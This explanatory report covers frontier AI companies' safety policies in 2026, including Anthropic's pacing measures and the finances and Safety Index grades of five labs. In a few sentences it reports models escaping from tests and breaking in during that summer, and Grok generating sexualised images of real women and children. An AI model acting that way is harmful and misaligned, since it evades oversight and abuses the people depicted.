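*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some of them now expect the company to make an effort on safety, but not one that would seriously interfere with business.

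Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that the company might loosen key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But it had also let people believe that the commitment to pause was firm, and some outsiders say employees told them it was. Because the company's own board could rewrite the commitment, its strength depended on the board's willingness to keep it, both in 2023 and in 2026.

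The critics have a good case on timing. Anthropic concedes in the new policy that the situation it describes, in which a careful company stops while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore dropped its promise because keeping it might one day do harm, although it had done none so far. Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and added an exception for that situation.

On the other hand, a company that secretly expects to break a promise doesn't help the public by keeping it on paper, because regulators who think that Anthropic will stop by itself have less reason to pass a law. The new policy also makes it harder for Anthropic to quietly use competitors as an excuse, because it has to publish its comparison with them and get approval from the board and the trust.

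### OpenAI's clause about competitors

OpenAI had added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the overall danger has changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

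This clause is narrower than Anthropic's revision because it applies only after a competitor has released a dangerous model. Its weakness is that OpenAI itself would judge whether the competitor's model was dangerous and inadequately safeguarded, at a time when OpenAI stood to lose customers to that model.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the finding about Astra's hacking ability, OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework, most of which dated from December 2023. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July, a step it described as streamlining ahead of a possible listing. OpenAI plans to involve outside organisations in the rewrite, and could use it to tighten or drop the clause about competitors.

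Before the crises of that summer, both companies had written that a competitor's behaviour could lead them to lower their own standards. If every company's safeguards depend on what the least careful company does, one reckless release can weaken the safeguards at all of them.

### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter on pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. According to Fortune, Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders and many of its staff had signed, and that the letter called for more coordination. Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. But executives have reason to care what so many employees think, because OpenAI's employees forced Sam Altman's return in 2023 by threatening to leave.

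On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models, and that commercial incentives could make the risks worse. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace together, and that the United States seek agreement with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

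Anthropic was meanwhile trying to make its products less annoying, and its September release reduced how often safeguards interrupted users. Interruptions can become less frequent because filters are more accurate and no longer flag a chemistry teacher's harmless questions, or because filters let more harmful requests through. Customers like having fewer interruptions in either case, so a company can't tell from sales figures which change it has made.

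### The measures of November 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law for frontier AI companies and listed what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. The delay to training and the delay to a release are separate measures affecting different models, though some news reports treated the first as the second.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main aims were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and no incident had caused the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

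Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, which catch dangerous requests and answers but were not yet good enough for more capable models. For similar reasons, it limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

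Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which then do the same. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic calls its shorter version an experiment.

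Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical employees in recent months, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were moving to this work when Amodei wrote. These moves have no end date, whereas most of the product engineers Anthropic moved to security work in the spring returned to their usual jobs within months.

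In *AI*, a summary of the essay, the commentator Parekh (2026) adds that Anthropic has put its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have evaluators inside the company.

This goes further than Anthropic's filing for investors had suggested, and further than the Responsible Scaling Policy required, unless Anthropic privately thinks it has the clear lead described in the appendix. But the measures are voluntary, so Anthropic can end them at will. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had objected to the summer's pauses for this reason. He told Fortune that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions to slow down.

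A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had really paused. It might have just finished a round of pretraining and needed its chips for later stages of training anyway, in which case it would be taking credit for a gap already in its schedule. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them see and publish its original training plan.

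### What the delay costs Anthropic

Starting pretraining later doesn't immediately lose Anthropic any sales, because customers keep paying for existing models. Most of its chips also stay busy. At the third-quarter rate of about $10bn, Anthropic spends about $4.6bn on compute and infrastructure in six weeks. If research takes 60 percent of that, as it did in 2025, and final training runs take a tenth of research spending, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI, then the runs account for roughly $280m. A large run uses more than the average share while it lasts, so the figure could be several times higher. But Anthropic would waste that money only if the chips sat idle. It can use them for experiments, safety research or customers, and it has plenty of such work, since it has been renting expensive short-term compute.

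The training delay costs Anthropic revenue later, when the new model launches late. If the model would add $5bn to quarterly revenue, launching it six weeks later would cost about $2.3bn, plus the revenue from any customers who moved to a competitor in the meantime. The pause in releases costs more in the short run, because Anthropic has already paid to train those models and could otherwise be selling them at the high prices new capabilities bring.

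The main loss is therefore lead time. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to twelve months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, and an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead.

Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price the week before, but they rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, closing at $106.45. The delay may not have caused the rise. Nolan reports that there were rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which might well have excited investors. Still, employees who feared that a safety delay would cut the value of their shares now have one counterexample.

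### How six weeks can become two or three days

The AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks this is slightly too low.

Amodei's figure of six weeks is how late one particular model will be, while Lifland's two to three days is how far AI research as a whole will fall behind. The first matters to a company whose rivals are about to launch their own models. The second is smaller because Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas with the models they have while the pretraining run is on hold. When the run starts in January, it can also use better methods and perhaps more chips than it would have had in November, so it makes up much of the lost time.

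What research loses is the help of the new model for six weeks. Suppose the new model would make research 6 percent faster than the old one does. Having it 42 days late then costs

42 days × 6% ≈ 2.5 days of progress.

The AI Futures Project's model is far more detailed than this example, which shows how a long delay to one AI model can have a small effect on overall progress. If the new AI model doubled the speed of research, the same delay would set research back by the full 42 days.

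The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate how much this would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The table shows its estimates beside Lifland's.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
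|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90-day wait | full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

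These estimates are uncertain, and they assume the wait continues throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. Even so, none of them is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one they are waiting for.

The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day delay, he changed the slower speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Even if six more generations of Claude separated today's models from the most dangerous ones, he wrote, the delays would add up to at most 84 days.

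The training delay therefore seems a poor way to gain time for the world, since Anthropic gives up perhaps half of its lead to postpone the danger by less than a week. But Amodei's stated purpose was to make this particular model harder to steal and better aligned, and neither benefit depends on how long the danger is postponed. Thieves who copied the weights of a frontier model could run it without any of Anthropic's safeguards, so six weeks spent preventing this could matter much more than the two or three days gained.

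### The argument against slowing down alone

Anthropic's revised policy depends on the claim that a company that slows down alone may make things worse. Two features of the race support this claim. Whichever company builds very capable AI first gets a large prize, but everyone bears the risk. Gan names both in the title of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

Suppose companies A and B compete for a prize worth 100. If no catastrophe occurs, each expects 50 when they move at the same speed. When only one goes fast, it expects 80 and the other 20. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys the prize is 10 percent if both go slowly, 20 percent if one goes fast and 30 percent if both do. If both go slowly, each therefore expects 90 percent of 50, or 45.

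| | B goes slowly | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | A gets 45, B gets 45 | A gets 16, B gets 64 |
| **A goes fast** | A gets 64, B gets 16 | A gets 35, B gets 35 |

A does better by going fast whatever B does. It gets 64 instead of 45 if B goes slowly, and 35 instead of 16 if B goes fast. The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 35 each. If both had gone slowly, they would have got 45 each, with a third of the risk.

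But these companies care only about the prize. Suppose each also counts a catastrophe as a loss of 200, because of the harm to everyone else. Depending on what B does, A now gets 25 or −24 if it goes slowly, and 24 or −25 if it goes fast, so going slowly is slightly better either way. In this example, a company that puts the harm at more than 190, nearly twice the prize, should slow down even if its competitor won't.

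Anthropic would presumably say that it cares about catastrophe at least that much. Its argument must also assume that slowing down alone does little or nothing to reduce the risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent whenever anyone goes fast, then A gives up most of the prize by slowing down and makes nobody safer, however much it cares. If a careless winner is more dangerous than a careful one, slowing down even increases the risk. Roger Dearnaley, another reader of StanislavKrym's post, gave an example in which Anthropic expects things to go well 80 percent of the time if it moves quickly but only 60 percent if someone else does, so stopping alone would be a bad bet.

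But any company can believe this about itself. If OpenAI's leaders have the same confidence in their own care and the same doubts about Anthropic's, both companies will race for the sake of safety, and at least one will be wrong about which of them is more careful.

A company also has options between stopping and racing. A six-week delay gives up only part of its lead and might influence other companies. Amodei calls this kind of influence a "race to the top". He says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies take more interest in the practice. He admits that a leading company has more of this influence but also speeds up the whole field.

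Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is then encouraging its competitors to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. Amodei also concedes that the method works to some extent from second place. If so, Anthropic loses less influence by falling six weeks behind than the argument for staying at the frontier implies, and it could slow down more than it has.

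### How competitors responded

In September, within hours of Amodei's first essay, Altman, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said they supported pacing, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, disagreed, and Washington then called the idea a hoax. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman said focusing more on safety would have a cost but would be worth it.

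On the day of the November essay, Altman published his own, which called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, though these could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. He also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). OpenAI had already paused some training twice that year, but only after its models had escaped from tests.

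The two companies favour different rules. Altman would limit how capable a model can be. Amodei prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, because this gives companies a reason to invest in safety. He is also open to limits on computing power for AI research. Lifland favours the computing limits, since nobody yet knows how to show reliably that a very capable model is safe. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that it will be hard for any company to pace its technology, and harder still for all the frontier developers to agree on a method.

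### Why the companies can't simply agree

Even if the companies did agree, they might be breaking the law. In the United States the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to release models later could look like a cartel restricting supply to keep prices high. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings. The court held that the association could not defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

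A company may still decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did, and companies may lobby together for a law. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. An agreement to share safety research would be much easier to defend than one to stop training for six months, but it would do less to change the payoffs in the table.

A legal requirement would avoid both the race and the competition problem, because it would slow every American company at once without an agreement between them. Johnson reports that Amodei wants a new law to let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is needed. Amodei would benefit from such a law, since Anthropic has already paid for some of the precautions its competitors would have to adopt. That is a reason to examine the details, but not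 to dismiss the idea. Lifland supports giving the government this power despite serious disagreements with Amodei.

One of those disagreements concerns China. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small, and rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower development, which an American lead of six to twelve months can't provide, and so wants the United States to pause AI research now and try to negotiate a slowdown with China.

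## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: laboratories paid for by a larger company

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI each belong to a company with other businesses that can help fund their research, while OpenAI and Anthropic have had to persuade outsiders to pay for theirs. Founders have also long held most of the votes in all three parent companies. Most of the evidence suggests that this arrangement has not made it easier for the three laboratories to spend another month on testing, publish what they find or keep old promises. That counts against the idea that the need for outside money is what puts pressure on safety.

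### What the parent companies spend

| | Alphabet (Google), July–Sept 2026 | Meta, July–Sept 2026 | SpaceX (xAI), Jan–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.6bn | $64.6bn | $4.7bn |
| Net profit or loss | $26.2bn | $9.9bn | −$4.3bn |
| Capital spending | $51.4bn | $34.9bn | $10.1bn |
| Capital spending as share of revenue | 40% | 54% | 215% |

These figures cover everything the parents build. Alphabet, for example, rents much of its computing capacity to cloud customers, including Anthropic.

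Alphabet's capital spending was 121 percent of the cash its businesses generated (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). Its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was negative for the second quarter in a row. Alphabet more than covered the gap by selling $28.7bn of notes and $12.4bn of new shares. In June it had announced plans to raise up to $80bn in equity, including $10bn from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway (Axios, 2026, *Alphabet seeks $80 billion to fund AI buildout*). It planned to spend $195bn to $205bn in 2026 and more in 2027 (S&P Global, 2026). Its commitments, some of which run past 2031, total $1.08tn (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*), more than Anthropic's.

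Even Alphabet, the richest of the parent companies, now raises money from outsiders, but it does so by choice. It would have had $18bn left over if it had spent only as much on equipment as it did a year earlier, about $24bn. OpenAI, by contrast, would probably have to stop most of its research to break even.

Investors can still punish Alphabet. Its shares fell more than 10 percent in after-hours trading when its revenue and adjusted earnings missed forecasts, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). The article also reports that stakes in companies including Anthropic and SpaceX brought Alphabet a $99bn gain in the second quarter and an $8.7bn loss in the third. Alphabet owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power, so Alphabet gets some money back when a customer leaves Gemini, Google's family of models, for Anthropic's Claude. Google should therefore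 lose less money than most companies would by holding a model back.

Meta pays for AI with advertising on Facebook and Instagram. It expects capital spending of $135bn to $145bn in 2026, and its free cash flow in the third quarter was −$2.1bn (Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). In October Meta announced a new class of non-voting shares, which would let it raise cash without diluting the control of its founder, Mark Zuckerberg (Hoffman (2026), in *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*). His control was never in much danger, since he owns 13 percent of Meta but has 61 percent of the votes (Gioino (2026), in *Zuckerberg owns 13% of Meta but controls 61% of its votes*), and Meta could have sold about $700bn of shares before he lost his majority (Gerut (2026), in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*). A proposed Californian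 wealth tax, which could cost him $12bn, seems the more pressing reason for the new shares. He could sell them to pay the tax and keep his votes.

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is much less able to afford an AI laboratory than Google or Meta. It bought xAI in February 2026, and its profitable satellite internet service, Starlink, is in effect subsidising xAI, according to Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX's Pre-IPO Financials*. In 2025 Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4bn, according to the investor Tunguz, which was not enough to cover the AI unit's loss of about $6.4bn and the another $12.7bn it spent on equipment. SpaceX went from a profit of $791m in 2024 to a loss of more than $4.9bn in 2025, and planned to raise between $50bn and $75bn by selling shares to the public (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)).

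The pace increased in the first quarter of 2026, when SpaceX put $7.72bn of its capital spending into AI and its cash fell from $24.75bn to $15.85bn, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. At that rate, the remaining cash would have lasted less than six months. xAI therefore still depends on investors even though it has a parent company, so Google and Meta are better tests of how secure funding affects safety.

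### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and covered its losses for years. In 2019 it wrote off £1.1bn that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind used this financial freedom partly for science, and gave away the protein shapes predicted by its AlphaFold system. It also wanted legal independence from Google so that a profit-seeking company would not control very powerful AI. Its negotiations with Google over this failed in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal.

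OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within weeks Google's management treated it as an emergency. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. Bloomberg reported that employees who tested Bard had asked the company not to launch it, and that one had called it a pathological liar. In April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The main job of the merged laboratory, Google DeepMind, was to build Gemini. In October 2024 it also took over the team behind the Gemini app, which made a research laboratory responsible for a consumer product. Search advertising funded Google's AI work both before and after ChatGPT, so a change in funding can't explain the change in Google's behaviour.

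In its best-documented lapse, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what it found. The model was then one of the strongest in the world, and Google had promised the White House in 2023 and an international summit in Seoul in 2024 that it would report publicly on such models. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that Google had already tested the model for safety, and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. But within days Google had let anyone use the experimental version for free.

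Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, about three weeks after the release, and outside experts complained that it left out most of what they needed. Google published more later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. It acknowledged to Time that the institute had received the model only after the release.

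Google may well have done the testing it described, but the late model card still mattered because outsiders could not check that testing while millions of people were using the model. The delay is also hard to attribute to cost, since writing up finished tests takes a few employees a few weeks. Waiting for the card would have reduced Google's lead over competitors but required very little cash.

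Google has since improved. It published a model card and a separate report on severe risks when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Its safety framework now covers manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). But the Index also found that Google had in effect cancelled an earlier commitment to pause if its safeguards fell short, and that it had no formal audit. Google has internal councils that review models, but the Index could not establish which of them, if any, can stop a release that executives want. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has that power, at least formally.

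### Meta's reorganisation and its risk reviews

Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work in June 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed developers. Meta paid $14.3bn for 49 percent of Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division, including some at its long-standing research laboratory, FAIR, but spared the small team building the most capable models.

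Meta was also changing how it reviewed its products for risk. For years, specialists had checked new features for harm to privacy, children and public debate before engineers could launch them. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR, citing internal documents, reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of these reviews. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision listing the risks and what to do about them. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex ones. In October it cut more than 100 people from its risk organisation, telling them that technology had taken over much of the routine work.

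The plan was not necessarily reckless, because if nine in ten reviews concern trivial changes, automating them could leave specialists more time for the rest. But the software, or the engineer filling in the form, could mistake a serious risk for a trivial one. The reviews dealt with Meta's products in general, so they provide little evidence about whether the company tests its models for dangerous abilities.

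But saving money was probably not Meta's main purpose, since faster launches would be worth far more to it. If each of 100 reviewers cost $500,000 a year, Meta saved $50m a year, about what it spends on capital projects in three hours.

Careful review by people doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In August 2025 Reuters published internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the guidelines, and the company removed that passage only after Reuters asked about it.

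A settlement with state attorneys general over harm to young users has since reduced Meta's operating income for the third quarter of 2026 by $10bn, to $13bn. The case covered Meta's products broadly, not only its chatbots. Such settlements create financial pressure in favour of safety, but this one came years after the conduct it punished.

Meta improved the safety documents for its models in 2026. It published a framework with more detail on how its models could cause severe harm, including by escaping human control, and ran more internal and external tests. The Index credits Meta for this, but notes that it did not test for manipulation, did not disclose its thresholds and had weakened its commitment to pause. The framework also gives Meta's board no power over whether to release a model. Even if it did, Zuckerberg could outvote the other shareholders and replace the directors, so the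 final decision is his. In October, Meta launched Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called "our first frontier model" (Meta, 2026). The Index had stopped collecting evidence four months earlier, so it does not cover how Meta prepared that release.

### Grok and the price of moving fast

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, but CNBC found that it had given up that status by May 2024. In March 2025 it merged with his social network, X, where millions of people can use its chatbot, Grok. After SpaceX bought xAI, Musk reorganised it into four teams, one each for the chatbot, a coding tool, an image and video generator, and software meant to do office work. xAI's new name is SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

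xAI set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 for a finished safety framework and missed it by more than three months. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, which xAI blamed on a faulty update to its instructions. The next day xAI launched Grok 4, its most capable model, with no safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called this irresponsible. They worked for competitors, but the missing report was a matter of record. xAI published a model card and its framework on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

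A worse failure followed in late December 2025, when people on X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and some of children, to show them in bikinis or undressed. Grok often complied in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children. Although the exact numbers are uncertain, the abuse was plainly widespread.

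On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images with Grok in replies. The British government objected that this made creating unlawful images a premium service. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, California and the European Union opened investigations. On 14 January, X announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers, a change it could have made at the start because it controlled the product.

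The Index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Two former employees had told The Verge much the same in February, and one said that Musk wanted Grok to be less restrained because he saw safety as a kind of censorship. The public record supports their account, though anonymous former staff may hold grudges. xAI's framework names nobody who decides whether a model is safe enough to release and creates no body to oversee the decision, so in practice the decision is left to Musk.

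### Why xAI's parent rents chips to Anthropic

SpaceX's filing also revealed that Anthropic, a competitor of xAI, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25bn a month for compute, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). That is more than four times the monthly revenue of SpaceX's AI unit, which includes X as well as xAI and took in $818m in the first quarter, or about $273m a month.

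The contract runs to May 2029 and is worth $15bn a year, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Morningstar calculates that the rent would repay SpaceX's spending on AI infrastructure in about a month, based on a building cost of $2.7m per megawatt that SpaceX deleted from a later draft. That estimate is almost certainly too short. Epoch AI puts the cost of a typical AI data centre at $38m per megawatt, so the deleted figure probably leaves out the chips. At Epoch AI's price, the roughly 500 megawatts implied by Morningstar's numbers would cost about $19bn, which the rent would take 15 months to repay, not counting electricity and staff.

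Even so, the contract is very good for SpaceX and could reduce the pressure on xAI to earn money from risky features. But the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reports that it has a 90-day exit clause. If so, SpaceX cannot count on receiving $45bn over three years, and Anthropic may be depending on chips that a competitor could withdraw at short notice.

The deal moves computing power from a company with little evident safety work to Anthropic, which does much more. It also helps Anthropic compete at the frontier and gives Musk money for the next data centre, so its overall effect on safety is unclear.

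### How the five companies compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes its Index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies from public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the domains they knew, against a fixed standard rather than against one another. The Index has 37 indicators in six domains, and each expert decided how to weight the indicators within a domain.

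| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |

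"Existential safety" means preparation for AI that could escape human control or cause a comparable disaster. A grade of A is worth 4 points, B 3, C 2 and D 1, with plus and minus adding or subtracting about 0.3. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. Google DeepMind's letters come to

(2.3 + 2.0 + 2.0 + 1.0 + 1.7 + 2.7) ÷ 6 = 1.95,

close to its official 2.01, which uses the unrounded grades. The overall letters in the results table appear to be rounded down. OpenAI's 2.28 is a C there, although it is nearly a C+, and the text once calls it one.

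On this measure, both companies that have depended on outside investors score higher than all three that have a parent company. The gap between OpenAI and Google is small, and they received the same grade in three of the six domains. Because the seven graders each used their own weights, a gap this small is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap between these two companies and Meta or xAI is too large to dismiss for that reason.

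The Index has other limits. It cannot capture most of what companies do internally, and it relies on their official statements being true. A company that tests carefully and publishes little will score badly. The indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey, which xAI did not do this time, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence. One governance indicator rewards a legal structure that puts safety above profit, so an ordinary subsidiary starts at a disadvantage. Leaving out the governance domain narrows the gap between OpenAI and Google slightly but does not change the order of the five.

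The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer's break-ins by their models. The break-ins would probably have lowered both companies' grades for current harms, but both also published a good deal about what went wrong, which might have raised their grades in other areas.

### Investors, competitors or leaders

The comparison counts against the idea that dependence on investors is the main problem. Google and Meta both had ample money when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and Meta cut its risk staff. xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the Index after it gained a parent company in February 2026, though some of that fall is due to the image scandal, which began before the merger.

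But this doesn't prove that investors do no harm. People who were worried about AI founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, and hired others with the same worries. Those companies may be more careful in spite of their investors, and might have been even more careful without them. Five companies are too few to separate the effect of how each one is funded from that of who founded it.

Competition explains the timing better than funding does, since Google changed course after ChatGPT while its source of money stayed the same. The Index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, some citing what competitors might do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that voluntary safety measures are eroding before governments have replaced them. The four companies have very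 different finances, so their shared retreat fits the argument that none of them wants to slow down alone.

Yet all five companies compete in the same market, and their scores run from 2.66 to 0.65. Being behind may account for some of the difference, because a company trying to catch up has more to gain from cutting corners. It doesn't explain why xAI took two weeks to stop Grok from undressing strangers in photos, when no frontier competitor was winning customers that way. Leaders' priorities seem to be the best explanation for the differences, but this reasoning risks being circular, because outsiders mostly infer those priorities from what the companies do. Public statements are a poor guide to those priorities. Musk warned about AI for years and donated to the Future of Life Institute in 2015. In 2023, he signed its letter calling for a six-month pause and founded xAI.

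None of these explanations accounts well for Meta's improvement. It rose from sixth place to fourth between the two latest editions of the Index, though its founder still controlled it, advertising still funded it and competition had not eased. Legal requirements may explain the rise. The Index notes that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, and California began to require such frameworks from large developers in January 2026. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had blamed poor grades in the previous edition partly on a lack of regulation, according to Fortune (2025). A legal duty to publish a framework won't make a company follow it carefully, but it does apply to companies whose leaders would not otherwise have written one.

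Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general votes so that impatient investors cannot force them to hurry. Zuckerberg and Musk have had that protection for years and have mostly used it to move faster, which makes the comparison uncomfortable for Anthropic.

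## What airlines, factories and Boeing show about financial pressure and safety

Economists have studied whether financial pressure makes airlines, factories and mines less safe. In these industries they can compare thousands of workplaces over many years, instead of only five AI companies. Most have found that companies short of money have somewhat more accidents. But companies whose products are selling unusually well can also have more accidents, and researchers disagree about whether being listed on the stock market makes a company more dangerous.

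### Companies short of money

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. In Rose's model, the number of accidents an airline should expect in a year is

expected accidents = departures × accident rate.

An airline's accident rate depends on its operating margin in the previous year, its experience, the length of its flights and conditions such as Alaskan weather. Rose used the previous year's margin because a crash is expensive and could itself lower profits in the year it happens. Airlines with margins 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

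Bad managers might both lose money and neglect maintenance, which would produce the same pattern. Rose therefore compared each airline with itself in other years, and the effect became larger. The effect seemed strongest for smaller airlines. Rose found no clear effect for the largest, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or regulators watched them more closely.

Frontier AI companies can also raise a lot of money, but no regulator inspects them as closely as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspects airlines. Their finances are far outside the range Rose studied. In the 1980s, most of the airlines had margins between about -10 and 10 percent, while OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was 109 percent of revenue.

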